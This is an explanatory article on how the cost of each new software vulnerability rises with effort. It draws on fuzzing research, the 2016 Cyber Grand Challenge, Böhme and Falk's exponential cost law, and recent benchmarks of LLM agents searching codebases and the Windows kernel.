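# The rising cost of automated vulnerability discovery, from fuzzing to large language models

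## Fuzzing, its costs and the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

Automated vulnerability discovery uses software to search other software for vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could use to break security. Defenders search for vulnerabilities to repair them and attackers search to exploit them, often with the same tools. After a defender has searched a program until nothing new turns up, an attacker with a hundred times the computing may still find more bugs. How many more depends on how much computing each additional bug takes with a given method, and a better method can change that number.

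For most of the past two decades, the standard method of automated vulnerability discovery has been fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which make it fail. A newer method uses LLM agents, large language models that read code, run tools and test their own guesses over many steps. The companies that run these models bill by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word.

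### How fuzzing and symbolic execution work

A greybox fuzzer starts from a seed, a valid input such as a small image file for an image viewer. It copies the seed and changes a few bytes at random. It changes only a few because, as Godefroid (2020) explains in *Fuzzing*, a program quickly rejects pure garbage, whereas a slightly damaged file gets past the first checks and into more of the code. The fuzzer then runs the program on the altered file and records the coverage, meaning which parts of the code ran. If the run reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps the file and later mutates it too. Otherwise it discards the file. Over millions of repetitions, the saved files reach deeper into the program. When an input crashes the program or triggers a tool that detects illegal memory access, the fuzzer saves that input so a developer can replay it to reproduce the bug.

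Coverage doesn't help a fuzzer find a failure that only one exact value triggers. In Godefroid's example, a program reads a 32-bit number x, adds 3, and fails only if the result is 13. All wrong guesses run the same code, so coverage can't show which guesses are closer, and a random guess succeeds once in 2³² tries, about 4.3 billion. Symbolic execution instead treats x as an unknown. It follows one run of the program, say with x = 0, and records the condition that kept the run from failing (x + 3 ≠ 13). It then reverses the condition to x + 3 = 13 and passes it to an equation solver, which returns x = 10.

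Repeating this at every branch would in theory cover every path through a program, but large programs have far too many paths, and some conditions are too complex for the solver. Symbolic execution takes much more computation per input than random mutation, but it produces some inputs that random mutation would practically never produce.

### What one more bug costs

The average cost of a bug is everything spent divided by everything found. The marginal cost is the cost of finding one more bug that is not yet known, and it is the figure that matters to someone deciding whether to go on. Take an invented fuzzing campaign in which each doubling of the budget brings in five new bugs:

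| Total spent | Bugs found | Average cost per bug | Cost per bug in the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | $100 | – |
| $2,000 | 15 | $133 | $200 |
| $4,000 | 20 | $200 | $400 |
| $8,000 | 25 | $320 | $800 |

Once the campaign has cost $8,000, the average is still only $320 per bug, but the last five bugs cost $800 each and the next five will cost $1,600 each.

Fuzzing costs more than machine time. In *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, a Microsoft data scientist splits the cost into a one-time setup cost, a cost per test run and a cost per bug found. The cost per bug covers repair and triage, which means checking whether a reported bug is real, new and serious. Under this model, a firm that looks only at money should stop when finding and managing the next bug costs more than the expected loss from leaving it, which is the cost of dealing with a vulnerability in the field multiplied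 by the chance that an outsider finds it. Attackers can do the same calculation with the gain from an exploit in place of the loss. A state-backed group with ample funds and no need for profit will keep fuzzing past the point where the firm stopped.

Published figures seldom cover all of this. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) put the cost of a new bug at 28 cents. Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon University ran its bug-finding system, Mayhem, on all 37,391 programs available for the Debian version of Linux, using three years of processor time on Amazon's machines. The runs produced 2.6 million crashes from 13,875 new bugs, or roughly 190 crashes per bug. Only 250 exploits would have let an attacker take control of a shell, at $21 each. The 28-cent figure is an average that apparently covers only machine time. Because Mayhem spent only a short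 time on each of many programs, the figure doesn't show what another year on a single program would have cost per bug.

In 2020, the software security researchers Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk found that each new bug takes exponentially more machines to find. They counted machines rather than money, and left out triage and repair, which a rich attacker can't scale up at will as they can machines.

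### Failure rates that fall as K/t

Security economists argued well before 2020 that the marginal cost of finding bugs rises. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, tried to explain why large systems become reliable more slowly than the odds for a single bug suggest. If a random test triggers some bug with probability ε, that bug survives t tests with probability e^(−εt), so the danger from any single bug shrinks exponentially. But a researcher named Adams reviewed the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems in the 1980s and found that the chance of the next test failing had fallen only as K/t, where K is a constant. By that rule, software that should run 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing.

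Brady and colleagues resolve the puzzle by adding up many bugs of widely varying rarity. Let the density of bugs with hit rate ε be K/ε. Each bug contributes ε·e^(−εt) to the failure rate after testing for time t. The two ε's cancel, and the sum over all bugs, ∫ K·e^(−εt) dε, is K/t. With this density, every tenfold range of rarity contains the same number of bugs, about 2.3K. Testing removes the common bugs quickly, but the next batch is just as large and ten times harder to hit. Adams's data match this density for the rarer bugs, though the counts for more common ones follow a steeper curve.

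If testers fix each bug as it appears, K/t is also the number of discoveries per test. Between test t₀ and test t they find

K/t₀ + … + K/t ≈ K × ln(t/t₀)

bugs, so total discoveries grow with the logarithm of effort. Each doubling of the tests adds 0.69K bugs, and the next bug takes t/K further tests on average, which means that its cost doubles whenever total effort doubles. The campaign in the table obeys this rule.

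As a first estimate, the formula predicts that an attacker who runs the defender's own fuzzer a hundred times as long, or about 6.6 doublings, will find about 6.6 times as many new bugs as the defender found in the last doubling. If the defender found three, the attacker should find about twenty. If the defender found none, that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Where the formula predicts one bug per doubling, a doubling will turn up none 37 per cent of the time by chance, and the attacker can still expect to find six or seven.

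Ross Anderson, the Cambridge security researcher among the three, later applied the argument to vulnerabilities. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he wrote that the cost per bug found by salaried testers "climbs steadily" until it is cheaper for the vendor to release a trial version and let unpaid users take over the testing. Rare bugs in large numbers favour the attacker. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find. Testing turns up one of them every thousand hours, so an attacker needs about that long to find a way in. A defender who has spent a million hours will have fixed about a thousand bugs, and has roughly one chance in a thousand of having fixed the one the attacker found.

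Anderson also worked out what happens when bugs become harder to find by a constant factor, and the same algebra applies in reverse to a better tool. A tool five times as fast finds bugs five times as quickly on the day testers adopt it. Once it has run for as many hours as the old tool did, the testers have removed more bugs, but they find new ones at roughly the same hourly rate as before the switch.

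All this assumes many independent bugs, random tests and prompt repair. A small program with a handful of bugs runs out of them. A greybox fuzzer does not test at random, since every input it saves changes what it tries next. The Microsoft analyst argues, however, that much the same mathematics holds for such fuzzers if one counts clusters of 3 to 15 bugs instead of single ones. The evidence is thinner for vulnerabilities than for IBM's failures in general. Anderson cites Rescorla's study of public vulnerability databases, which found that discovery used up the supply of vulnerabilities very slowly. That is consistent with K/t, but Anderson acknowledges that the rate of discovery may not have been falling at all.

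The estimate of 6.6 doublings assumes that everyone searches in the same way, and this is its most troublesome assumption for a defender. Brady and colleagues note that when a team reaches the point of diminishing returns and hands the program to another tester, the new tester often finds important bugs quite quickly. The Microsoft post describes the same pattern with fuzzers. After millions of runs with a sophisticated fuzzer, someone finds many more bugs with five lines of Python. During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft typically ran its symbolic-execution tool, SAGE, after all the other checks, and by Godefroid's account SAGE still found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing turned up. The estimate does not apply to an attacker with a different method, who starts where bugs still take little effort to find.

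### The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Defense Department, compared rival methods on equal hardware in its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for machines that, without human help, find vulnerabilities, prove them with working exploits and patch them. More than 100 teams entered and seven reached the final in Las Vegas. Their machines were Mayhem, Xandra, Mechanical Phish, Rubeus, Galactica, Jima and Crspy (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem came from ForAllSecure, the company that Brumley's group had founded.

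DARPA wrote a simplified operating system, DECREE, for the event. It had seven system calls, the requests that a program can make of the operating system, while Linux has more than 300. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), who built the third-placed machine, explain in *Mechanical Phish* that the small number helped them because symbolic execution needs a model of every call, and writing hundreds of models is tedious. Each team had 64 servers, with a total of 1,280 processor cores and 16 terabytes of memory. The final ran for 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, according to the archive in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The machines faced 82 programs that DARPA had commissioned and seeded with bugs. Machines earned points for exploits that worked against their rivals, and for patches that blocked exploits without slowing a program down or breaking it.

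Mayhem combined fuzzing and symbolic execution in a loop. Brumley attributes 67 per cent of the bugs it found to fuzzing and 33 per cent to symbolic execution, but warns that this split understates how much the two worked together. Often the symbolic executor reached a promising piece of code and handed over to the fuzzer, which then found the bug. Mechanical Phish had a similar design. AFL, a well-known greybox fuzzer, did most of the searching, and a component called Driller took AFL's saved inputs and solved for new ones that would reach branches the saved inputs had not. *Driller* (2016) reports that, in a trial on 126 programs from the qualifying round, this combination found as many vulnerabilities as the round's top-scoring team had in the same time.

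Mechanical Phish exploited 15 of the 82 programs in the final, more than any other machine; the next best exploited 11. Together, the seven machines wrote 421 new pieces of security software, according to Communications of the ACM. They also found some vulnerabilities that DECREE's designers had not put there, and one machine demonstrated a version of a notorious flaw in the mail program Sendmail. Researchers had published papers asking why automatic tools kept missing that flaw.

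Mayhem won with 270,042 points even though a failure halfway through the contest stopped it from finding new exploits. From then on it relied on its existing lead and passive defense. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues calculated that a machine that never attacked and never patched would have scored 255,678, enough for third place. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which machine was best at finding vulnerabilities.

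The winner, Mayhem, then played against the best human teams in the Capture the Flag tournament at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge for DARPA, had said that anything but last place would be shocking. Mayhem came last of the fifteen teams, with 72,047 points to the champions' 113,555, but it was only 1,321 points behind the team above it and was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. Shellphish, the team behind Mechanical Phish, had also qualified with its human players, and it let its machine use their interactions with the target programs as seeds. By building on human inputs, Mechanical Phish found more than half of the vulnerabilities that the people and machine discovered together, including some in code that it could not have reached alone.

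The contest gives only rough figures for the effort required per bug. Mechanical Phish had about 11,800 core-hours available in the final, or nearly 800 for each program it exploited, but this figure includes all of its patching and testing. Preparation took far more effort. Shellphish put about three person-years into its machine, and ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* reports thousands of hours over two years. The core-hour figures also do not apply to ordinary software. Walker conceded, in the Defense Department's *DARPA: Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity*, that the prototypes used a huge amount of computing on small example services, whose bugs were less complex than real ones. DARPA used real open-source code in a later contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which *SoK* (2026) describes. Because every team in 2016 had the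 same 1,280 cores for the same nine hours, the results do not show how many more of the 82 programs could have been exploited with ten times the hardware.

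## Böhme and Falk's 2020 result: each new bug costs exponentially more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, used more than four years of processor time to test how adding machines affects fuzzing on almost three hundred open-source programs. Doubling the machines let a fuzzer find the same bugs in half the time, but finding each new bug required exponentially more machines.

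### How Böhme and Falk simulated more machines

Böhme and Falk ran two greybox fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, on three collections of programs. The collections included OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes important open-source software, and the Fuzzer Test Suite, which Google uses to compare fuzzers.

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
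| 263 from OSS-Fuzz | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 from the Fuzzer Test Suite, all with known vulnerabilities | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 96 hours (90 days for libxml2) | 10 |

Böhme and Falk counted species, Böhme's term for any distinct thing a fuzzer can discover, such as a bug or a branch in the code. Most of their data concern code coverage. They could count vulnerabilities only in the Fuzzer Test Suite, and only one per program, because LibFuzzer stops at its first crash. Each "new vulnerability" in their results is therefore in a different program.

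Each campaign ran on a single processor core. To simulate 32 machines, Böhme and Falk divided every time stamp by 32, so "eight minutes on 32 machines" means the first 4 hours and 16 minutes of an ordinary run. This method treats 32 machines as one machine 32 times as fast, and it assumes that every useful input reaches every machine instantly and without overhead. Real machines would do worse. In a small trial, 32 greybox fuzzers that did not share their saved inputs scaled hardly better than 32 blackbox fuzzers, which ignore coverage.

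### Three laws, and the gap between old bugs and new ones

Under the first law, the exponential cost law, the number of species found in a given time grows at most linearly when the number of machines grows exponentially. In eight-minute campaigns on the Fuzzer Test Suite, going from one machine to 32 added roughly four vulnerabilities across the 25 programs. A linear fit against the number of doublings accounts for 97.26 per cent of the variation there, and for 98.83 per cent of the variation in the number of crashed campaigns on OSS-Fuzz.

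These fits show that returns diminish steeply, but five doublings are too few to determine the exact shape of the discovery curve. A curve in which total discoveries grow with the fifth root of the number of machines would also score about 99 per cent over that range, and *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses a power law for the discovery rate.

Under the second law, the time needed to find the same species shrinks in proportion to the number of machines. One machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose a certain number of vulnerabilities in the Fuzzer Test Suite, and 512 machines took less than a minute to expose the same number. The second figure follows directly from the way the experimenters scaled their data, since 5 hours and 40 minutes divided by 512 is 40 seconds, so it is hardly a separate finding.

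The third law is that the chance of finding one particular species in a fixed time roughly doubles each time the number of machines doubles, until discovery becomes likely and the chance levels off. Böhme and Falk compare this to buying lottery tickets or rolling dice. Six dice are only about four times as likely as one die to show at least one six, because some of the sixes coincide. In the experiments, LibFuzzer found the vulnerability in the network library c-ares within twenty seconds in every run, even on one machine, but it never found those in the libraries HarfBuzz and Little CMS.

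Together, the laws imply that adding machines helps far more with rediscovering old bugs than with discovering new ones. An attacker who runs the defender's fuzzer on a hundred times as many machines can expect to find a month's worth of the defender's bugs in about seven hours. Over the rest of the month, the attacker gains only the new bugs found in 6.6 further doublings of fuzzing time. If the defender has fixed all the earlier bugs and users have installed the fixes, the attacker gains nothing from the first seven hours. Otherwise, those bugs are the easiest way in.

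Böhme and Falk recommend comparing fuzzers by how long each one takes to find the same bugs or reach the same coverage, because a small lead in coverage after equal time may mean that one is much more efficient.

### Why S-shaped curves add up to a straight line

To explain the first law, they used a model that Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, had taken from ecology. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest soon has the common species and then waits longer and longer for each new one. In the model, every test input is an insect, and each input belongs to species i with a fixed probability pᵢ. The chance that n inputs all miss that species is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of species found is

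S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

In the time one machine runs n inputs, 2ˣ machines run 2ˣn inputs and find S(2ˣn) species. In this model, doubling the machines has the same effect as doubling the time.

If one machine has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a bug in a month, a thousand machines have a 0.1 per cent chance. With 65,536 machines the chance is 6 per cent, with a million it is 63 per cent, and with 4.2 million it is 98 per cent. Plotted against doublings of the number of machines, these chances form an S-curve that is almost flat near zero, climbs over about six doublings, and flattens near 100 per cent. A bug a thousand times rarer has the same curve, shifted ten doublings to the right.

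If bugs lie evenly along this scale, as in the model of Brady and colleagues, the same number of S-curves are climbing at any point in the campaign. The curves to the left have finished, and those far to the right have barely begun. If each doubling of rarity contains five bugs, each doubling of the machines finds five more, and the total is a straight line. In a 2023 talk for the series It Will Never Work in Theory, Böhme showed that a single bug produces one step, ten bugs produce a wavy line, and with more bugs the waves disappear.

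The simplest case has one species per doubling of rarity, with pᵢ = 2⁻ⁱ. Half of all inputs belong to the first species, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on.

| Species | Share of inputs | Chance of discovery after 1,024 inputs | Chance of discovery after 2,048 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | 1 in 256 | 98% | over 99% |
| 9th | 1 in 512 | 86% | 98% |
| 10th | 1 in 1,024 | 63% | 86% |
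| 11th | 1 in 2,048 | 39% | 63% |
| 12th | 1 in 4,096 | 22% | 39% |
| 13th | 1 in 8,192 | 12% | 22% |
| **Expected total, all species** | | **10.3** | **11.3** |

Doubling the inputs gives each species the chance of being found that the next more common species had before, so the column moves down by one row and the total rises by one. The eleventh discovery or so takes about a thousand inputs, and the next takes about two thousand, in line with the K/t rule.

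Böhme and Falk also simulated up to 1,000 species, with rarities drawn evenly from a range of 32 doublings. The curve was S-shaped for a single species and close to straight for 1,000. They present the simulation as an explanation, not a proof. The nearly straight curve depends on the even spread of rarities, which they infer from the straight lines in their data, so the simulation is not independent evidence for those lines.

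### The Google example

The paper opens with an imagined case in which Google's fuzzers have stopped finding bugs after a month on 25,000 machines. Google then runs them on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. According to Böhme and Falk, an attacker who then ran the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines would find at most five unknown critical bugs. With 5 million machines, the attacker would have about a 15 per cent chance, at most, of finding one.

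The first estimate follows from the law: another hundredfold increase brings at most another five bugs. The second doesn't. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so one doubling should bring

5 × log 2 / log 100 ≈ 0.75 bugs.

If the bugs turn up independently, an expected 0.75 bugs means a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one. The paper shows no calculation for its 15 per cent, but the figure matches log 2 / log 100, or 0.1505, which would be the expected number of bugs per doubling if the hundredfold increase had found one bug instead of five. Most likely the factor of five was left out. The words "or less" don't explain the difference, because a law that sets an upper limit of 0.75 bugs does not by itself justify a limit of 15 per cent. The difference matters to a defender because an attacker with only twice Google's machines has a better than even chance of finding a critical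 bug, rather than the one in seven that the paper's figure implies.

### Where the law breaks down

The law fails when all the remaining bugs are equally hard to find. If one machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each of 100 bugs in a month, ten machines would find one bug on average in that time, 100 machines nearly ten, and 1,000 machines 63. Ten times as many machines find about ten times as many bugs until the bugs begin to run out. The law also fails when only one bug is left, because the chance of finding it grows in proportion to the number of machines until that chance is no longer small.

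In other cases, finding a new species takes even more inputs than the law implies. Böhme ran AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo and estimated how many more inputs it would need to find a new path, meaning a new route through the code. He based the estimate on the number of paths that exactly one input had taken. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs there were 447 of these, or one per 142,000 inputs, so the next new path should take roughly 142,000 more. Twelve hours later, with the running time doubled, the estimate had risen ninefold to 1.3 million, because AFL had by then found about 98 per cent of the paths it could reach.

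Böhme and Falk saw similar slowdowns in the six programs they fuzzed with AFL. In three of them, the number of saved inputs grew less than linearly. In the network analyser Wireshark, 64 simulated machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

For the OSS-Fuzz experiments, Böhme and Falk removed the projects' seed corpora, the collections of starting files that developers supply, because LibFuzzer often stopped discovering new code soon after the start when it had them. They also excluded programs that crashed or stopped yielding new code within minutes. Their straight lines therefore describe fuzzers that start without seed files. A defender with years of saved inputs is at a later point on the curve, where it may already be flat.

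Discovery can also speed up. In the XML library libxml2, coverage unexpectedly began to grow faster, so Böhme and Falk extended the campaign to 90 days, the equivalent of 2,880 machines for 45 minutes. They found two phases, each almost perfectly straight. One plausible cause is the feedback in a greybox fuzzer. Once the fuzzer saves an input that gets past some check, everything behind that check becomes easier to reach. The probabilities pᵢ then change, although the model requires them to be fixed. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) confirms that the chance of finding a specific error rises during such a campaign.

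In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, but it rose sharply around the sixth hour and reached 5,392 after a week. Böhme argues that these surges become rarer and smaller. A greybox fuzzer that finds nothing new keeps mutating the same files, and in the long run it behaves like a blackbox fuzzer.

The law also assumes that the program stays the same. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, examined about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions, typically one short session a day, on 878 projects whose code kept changing. The fuzzer found a bug in 36 per cent of the projects in the first session and 20 per cent in the second. If the share had kept falling in inverse proportion to the number of sessions, it would have been 1.4 per cent by the 26th. It was 4.9 per cent, and afterwards it hovered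 around a median of 2.2 per cent, declining only slightly over more than two thousand sessions. New code is the obvious explanation. Earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, cited in the paper, traced 77 per cent of fuzzing bugs to recent changes. For a program under active development, the amount of fuzzing needed to find another bug may stay level for years even if the old bugs are getting exponentially harder to find.

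### Faster parallel fuzzing and better fuzzers

In *UniFuzz*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported a result that they thought might contradict the law. Their system, which they later renamed UltraFuzz, runs AFL on up to 128 cores under a central scheduler. They compared it with AFL on a single core for an equal number of core-hours, counting 128 cores for one hour the same as one core for 128 hours. The parallel system found on average 9 per cent more paths at 4 core-hours and 28 per cent more at 128, even though dividing the work should waste some of it. Coordination took only 0.4 per cent of the cores' time, so assuming that sharing has no overhead is not absurd at this scale. In some cases, however, 128 busy cores did worse than 64 busy cores with another 64 idle.

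Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to how AFL allocates mutations. When a saved input leads to a new path, AFL doubles the number of mutations it tries on that input. If two inputs would lead to the same new path, a single core doubles the mutations only for the one it tries first, while parallel cores can double them for both. The speed-up therefore comes from a better division of effort among the saved inputs, and returns still diminish. On the cryptography library BoringSSL, 32 times the computing raised the parallel system's total from 1,100 paths to only 1,544.

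Their results for single-core AFL on the font library FreeType are a more serious problem for the law:

| Hours of fuzzing | Paths found | New paths in the latest doubling | Computing time per new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,538 | – | – |
| 8 | 2,786 | 248 | 1.0 minutes |
| 16 | 3,270 | 484 | 1.0 minutes |
| 32 | 4,173 | 903 | 1.1 minutes |
| 64 | 6,257 | 2,084 | 0.9 minutes |
| 128 | 8,044 | 1,787 | 2.1 minutes |

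Under the exponential cost law, the last column should double from row to row, but it stayed at about a minute until the 64th hour. The figures are averages of three runs and count paths rather than bugs, but Böhme and Falk meant their law to cover paths too. The law is best read as a common pattern with exceptions in both directions.

Cornelius Aschermann, a fuzzing researcher, raised a different objection when Böhme and Falk asked for comments on Twitter. He argued that the difficulty of finding a bug is not fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can reduce the computing required "by orders of magnitude". His example was a grammar fuzzer, which generates files that follow the rules of a file format. These files pass the checks that reject most random files, so the fuzzer covers more code with a fraction of the computing.

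Böhme and Falk agree that adding machines is not enough and that fuzzers must become smarter. They liken the benefit to compound interest, saying that small gains in the chance of discovery grow large in the long run. In their model, though, a single improvement doesn't compound. A fuzzer that is 10 per cent more likely to hit every bug is worth 10 per cent more machines, or about a seventh of a doubling, and a thousandfold improvement is worth ten doublings.

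Real improvements seldom help with every bug equally. A grammar fuzzer may make some bugs thousands of times easier to find, but Böhme points out that a fuzzer producing only valid inputs can never trigger a bug that needs an invalid one. The 2020 laws cover only fuzzers that choose their inputs at random, so he excludes symbolic execution from his model. Symbolic execution is designed to send every input down a new path and has no chance of repeating one it has explored, whereas a random fuzzer increasingly repeats paths it has already covered.

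## How many more bugs LLM agents find as spending rises

An LLM agent that searches the same program twice will report partly different bugs, because language models choose their output partly at random. Two runs with identical instructions open different files and follow different guesses. Each run has some chance of finding a particular bug, as each input does in fuzzing. Willison (2026) summarises the views of the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who attributes the agents' success to built-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force. Fuzzers also use brute force, but they lack the built-in knowledge and pattern matching.

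An agent can read the condition x + 3 = 13 in Godefroid's example and choose x = 10. It can also report failures that cause no crash. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) describes an Android cropping tool that left the cropped-out part of a picture in the file. Researchers noticed the leak five years after Google released the tool, and a fuzzer that detects only crashes would never have found it.

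An agent also learns during a run, so what it works out about a file format in the first hour can help it find bugs in the third. Böhme and Falk's model requires each bug's chance of discovery to stay fixed, which is reasonable for separate runs that start from scratch but not for successive hours of one run. Adding runs may therefore produce a different discovery curve from lengthening them, even with the same LLM and budget.

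### Three shapes of discovery curve

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* gives a general formula for the discovery rate after a search has lasted for time t:

R(t) = C·t^(−α)

C sets the initial rate and α sets how quickly it falls. Both depend on the software as well as on the searcher. Adding up the rate from t₁ to t₂ gives the number of bugs found in between:

C/(1 − α) × [t₂^(1−α) − t₁^(1−α)]

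At α = 1 this expression divides by zero, and the sum is C × ln(t₂/t₁) instead. This is the exponential cost law, with C replacing K in the K/t rule. For any α, each doubling of effort finds 2^(1−α) times as many bugs as the previous doubling. The next bug takes about t^α/C more effort, an amount that grows by a factor of 2^α whenever total effort doubles.

| α | Bugs found in each doubling of effort | Total number of bugs | Cost of the next bug after each doubling |
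|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 times as many as in the last | grows as t^0.6 | 1.3 times as high |
| 1 | as many as in the last | grows as the logarithm of t | 2 times as high |
| 2 | half as many as in the last | levels off | 4 times as high |

The paper uses an α of 2 to 4 for blackbox fuzzers and about 0.4 for bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The fuzzer curves are much steeper than Böhme and Falk's straight lines, which have an α of 1. Every curve must eventually flatten because a program contains finitely many bugs, but that point may be far off. According to *SoK*, researchers still don't know whether finding vulnerabilities depletes them. One study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found a decline in vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

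*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* compares two imagined AI systems with the bounty hunters. The first has the hunters' α of 0.4 but works ten times as fast. The second starts at the hunters' pace but has an α of 0.04, so it hardly slows down. The second system eventually finds more bugs per week, but how soon depends on what "ten times as fast" means. If the first system finds ten times as many bugs from the first week, the second needs 11.5 years to overtake its weekly rate. If the first system instead makes ten times as many attempts, it also uses up the easy bugs sooner, so it finds only 10^0.6, or about four, times as many per week as the hunters, and the second overtakes it in 11 months. The paper favours the first system for testing before release, when the aim is to leave few vulnerabilities for attackers. The α values for both systems are assumptions, and the paper has no measurements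 of AI systems.

### Repeated runs on ordinary bugs

The most detailed data on repeated runs cover ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had agents search 20 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript as they stood on 1 January 2025. They compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Programs in these languages don't have the memory errors that many fuzzing campaigns look for.

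An agent told to audit a whole project stopped after a handful of findings, so the experimenters divided the projects into 740 sets of files and gave each set its own session. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, this raised the number of findings from 65 to an average of 2,774 and the cost from about $1 to about $15.

They ran this search ten times with Luna and five times with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On average, 57 per cent of the findings from one Luna run also appeared in another. They counted how many findings appeared in exactly one run, two runs, and so on, and fitted three models to the counts.

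Paina and colleagues rejected two models that assume a finite pool of findings. In the simplest model, every finding is equally likely to appear. For Luna, this model gives a pool of 7,577 findings, barely more than the 7,472 that the ten runs had already produced. But runs six to ten had raised the total from 5,689, and new findings showed no sign of running out. The second model lets the chances vary from one finding to another.

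They could not reject the third, a "stable-beta process", though only narrowly for Luna (p-value 0.064). In this model, some findings appear in nearly every run, and the supply of rarer ones is unlimited. The number of findings whose chance of appearing in a run is near p is proportional to p^(−1−σ) when p is small. Setting σ = 0 gives the density that Brady and colleagues used, which has equally many bugs in every tenfold range of rarity. The fitted σ was 0.29 for Luna and 0.26 for Muse Spark, so each tenfold range holds almost twice as many findings as the more common range before it.

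After many runs, the total grows as the number of runs to the power σ, so α is 1 − σ, or 0.71 to 0.74. At Luna's price of $15 a run, the fitted model gives these figures, the last row being an extrapolation:

| Runs | Total cost | Distinct findings | New in the latest doubling | Cost per new finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | 2,640 | – | – |
| 2 | $30 | 3,780 | 1,140 | 1.3 cents |
| 4 | $60 | 5,170 | 1,390 | 2.2 cents |
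| 8 | $120 | 6,860 | 1,680 | 3.6 cents |
| 16 | $240 | 8,900 | 2,040 | 5.9 cents |

The last column rises by about 64 per cent from row to row, whereas it would double under the exponential cost law. Ten runs are enough to distinguish these two curves. The second finite-pool model matched the counts badly even at its best fit, which was at the edge of the model's permitted range, where it is nearly identical to the exponential cost law.

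The results above are for reported findings, some of which are wrong. A panel of LLM judges confirmed 85 of 100 sampled findings from Luna's first run and 65 of 100 from Muse Spark's. The rarest findings may be less reliable. Paina and colleagues point out that if the number of findings keeps growing while the number of real bugs is finite, nearly all findings must eventually be false.

The bugs that maintainers fixed provide a partial check. Five Muse Spark runs together produced 96 per cent more distinct findings than one run, but found only 68 per cent more of the fixed bugs (26.7 per cent of them, up from 15.9 per cent). Either rare findings are more often false, or maintainers tend to fix the bugs that agents find easily. For real bugs, α may therefore be closer to 1 than the fitted value.

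Paina and colleagues also varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks. As Luna's effort rose from low to extra high, the cost of a search rose from $8 to $131 and the number of findings from 2,027 to 6,636, an average of about 1,140 more findings per doubling of cost. The gain per doubling grew from about 820 at the low end of the range to 1,290 at the high end, which suggests an α below 1. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol's gain stayed nearly constant, at about 2,140 findings per doubling and then 2,000, which is close to the exponential cost law.

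Most of these settings had only one run each. Raising effort also differs from repeated sampling, because a model that thinks longer about a file may become able to find bugs that it would almost never have found at lower effort. A straight line here therefore doesn't test Böhme and Falk's explanation. Ten medium-effort Luna runs cost about $150 and produced 7,472 distinct findings, slightly more than higher effort produced for about the same money.

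### Longer searches in the Windows kernel

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of longer runs for vulnerabilities. Seven models searched 12 components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, for vulnerabilities without source code or hints. Each agent had a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions, a debugger, and a test machine it could crash.

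Each campaign covered one component and ran for 3 million output tokens, which are the tokens the model writes. The experimenters counted a bug only if the agent's crash recurred on fresh machines and an LLM judge accepted the explanation and found no duplicate. These counts are therefore more reliable than those in PROBE.

Over its 12 campaigns, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found a total of 51 bugs in the first million tokens of each campaign, 22 in the second and 43 in the third. Grok 4.7 found 18, 6 and 1, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 10, 7 and 2. The table's last column is calculated as if each million tokens cost a third of the total, which is close to the recorded split for all models together.

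| Model | Bugs in the first 2 million tokens | Bugs in the third million | Average cost per bug | Cost per bug in the third million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 73 | 43 | $37 | $33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 14 | $175 | $230 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24 | 1 | $165 | $1,400 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 2 | $11 | $35 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 8 | $165 | $100 |
| GLM 5.3 | 8 | 5 | $386 | $330 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | $23 | – |

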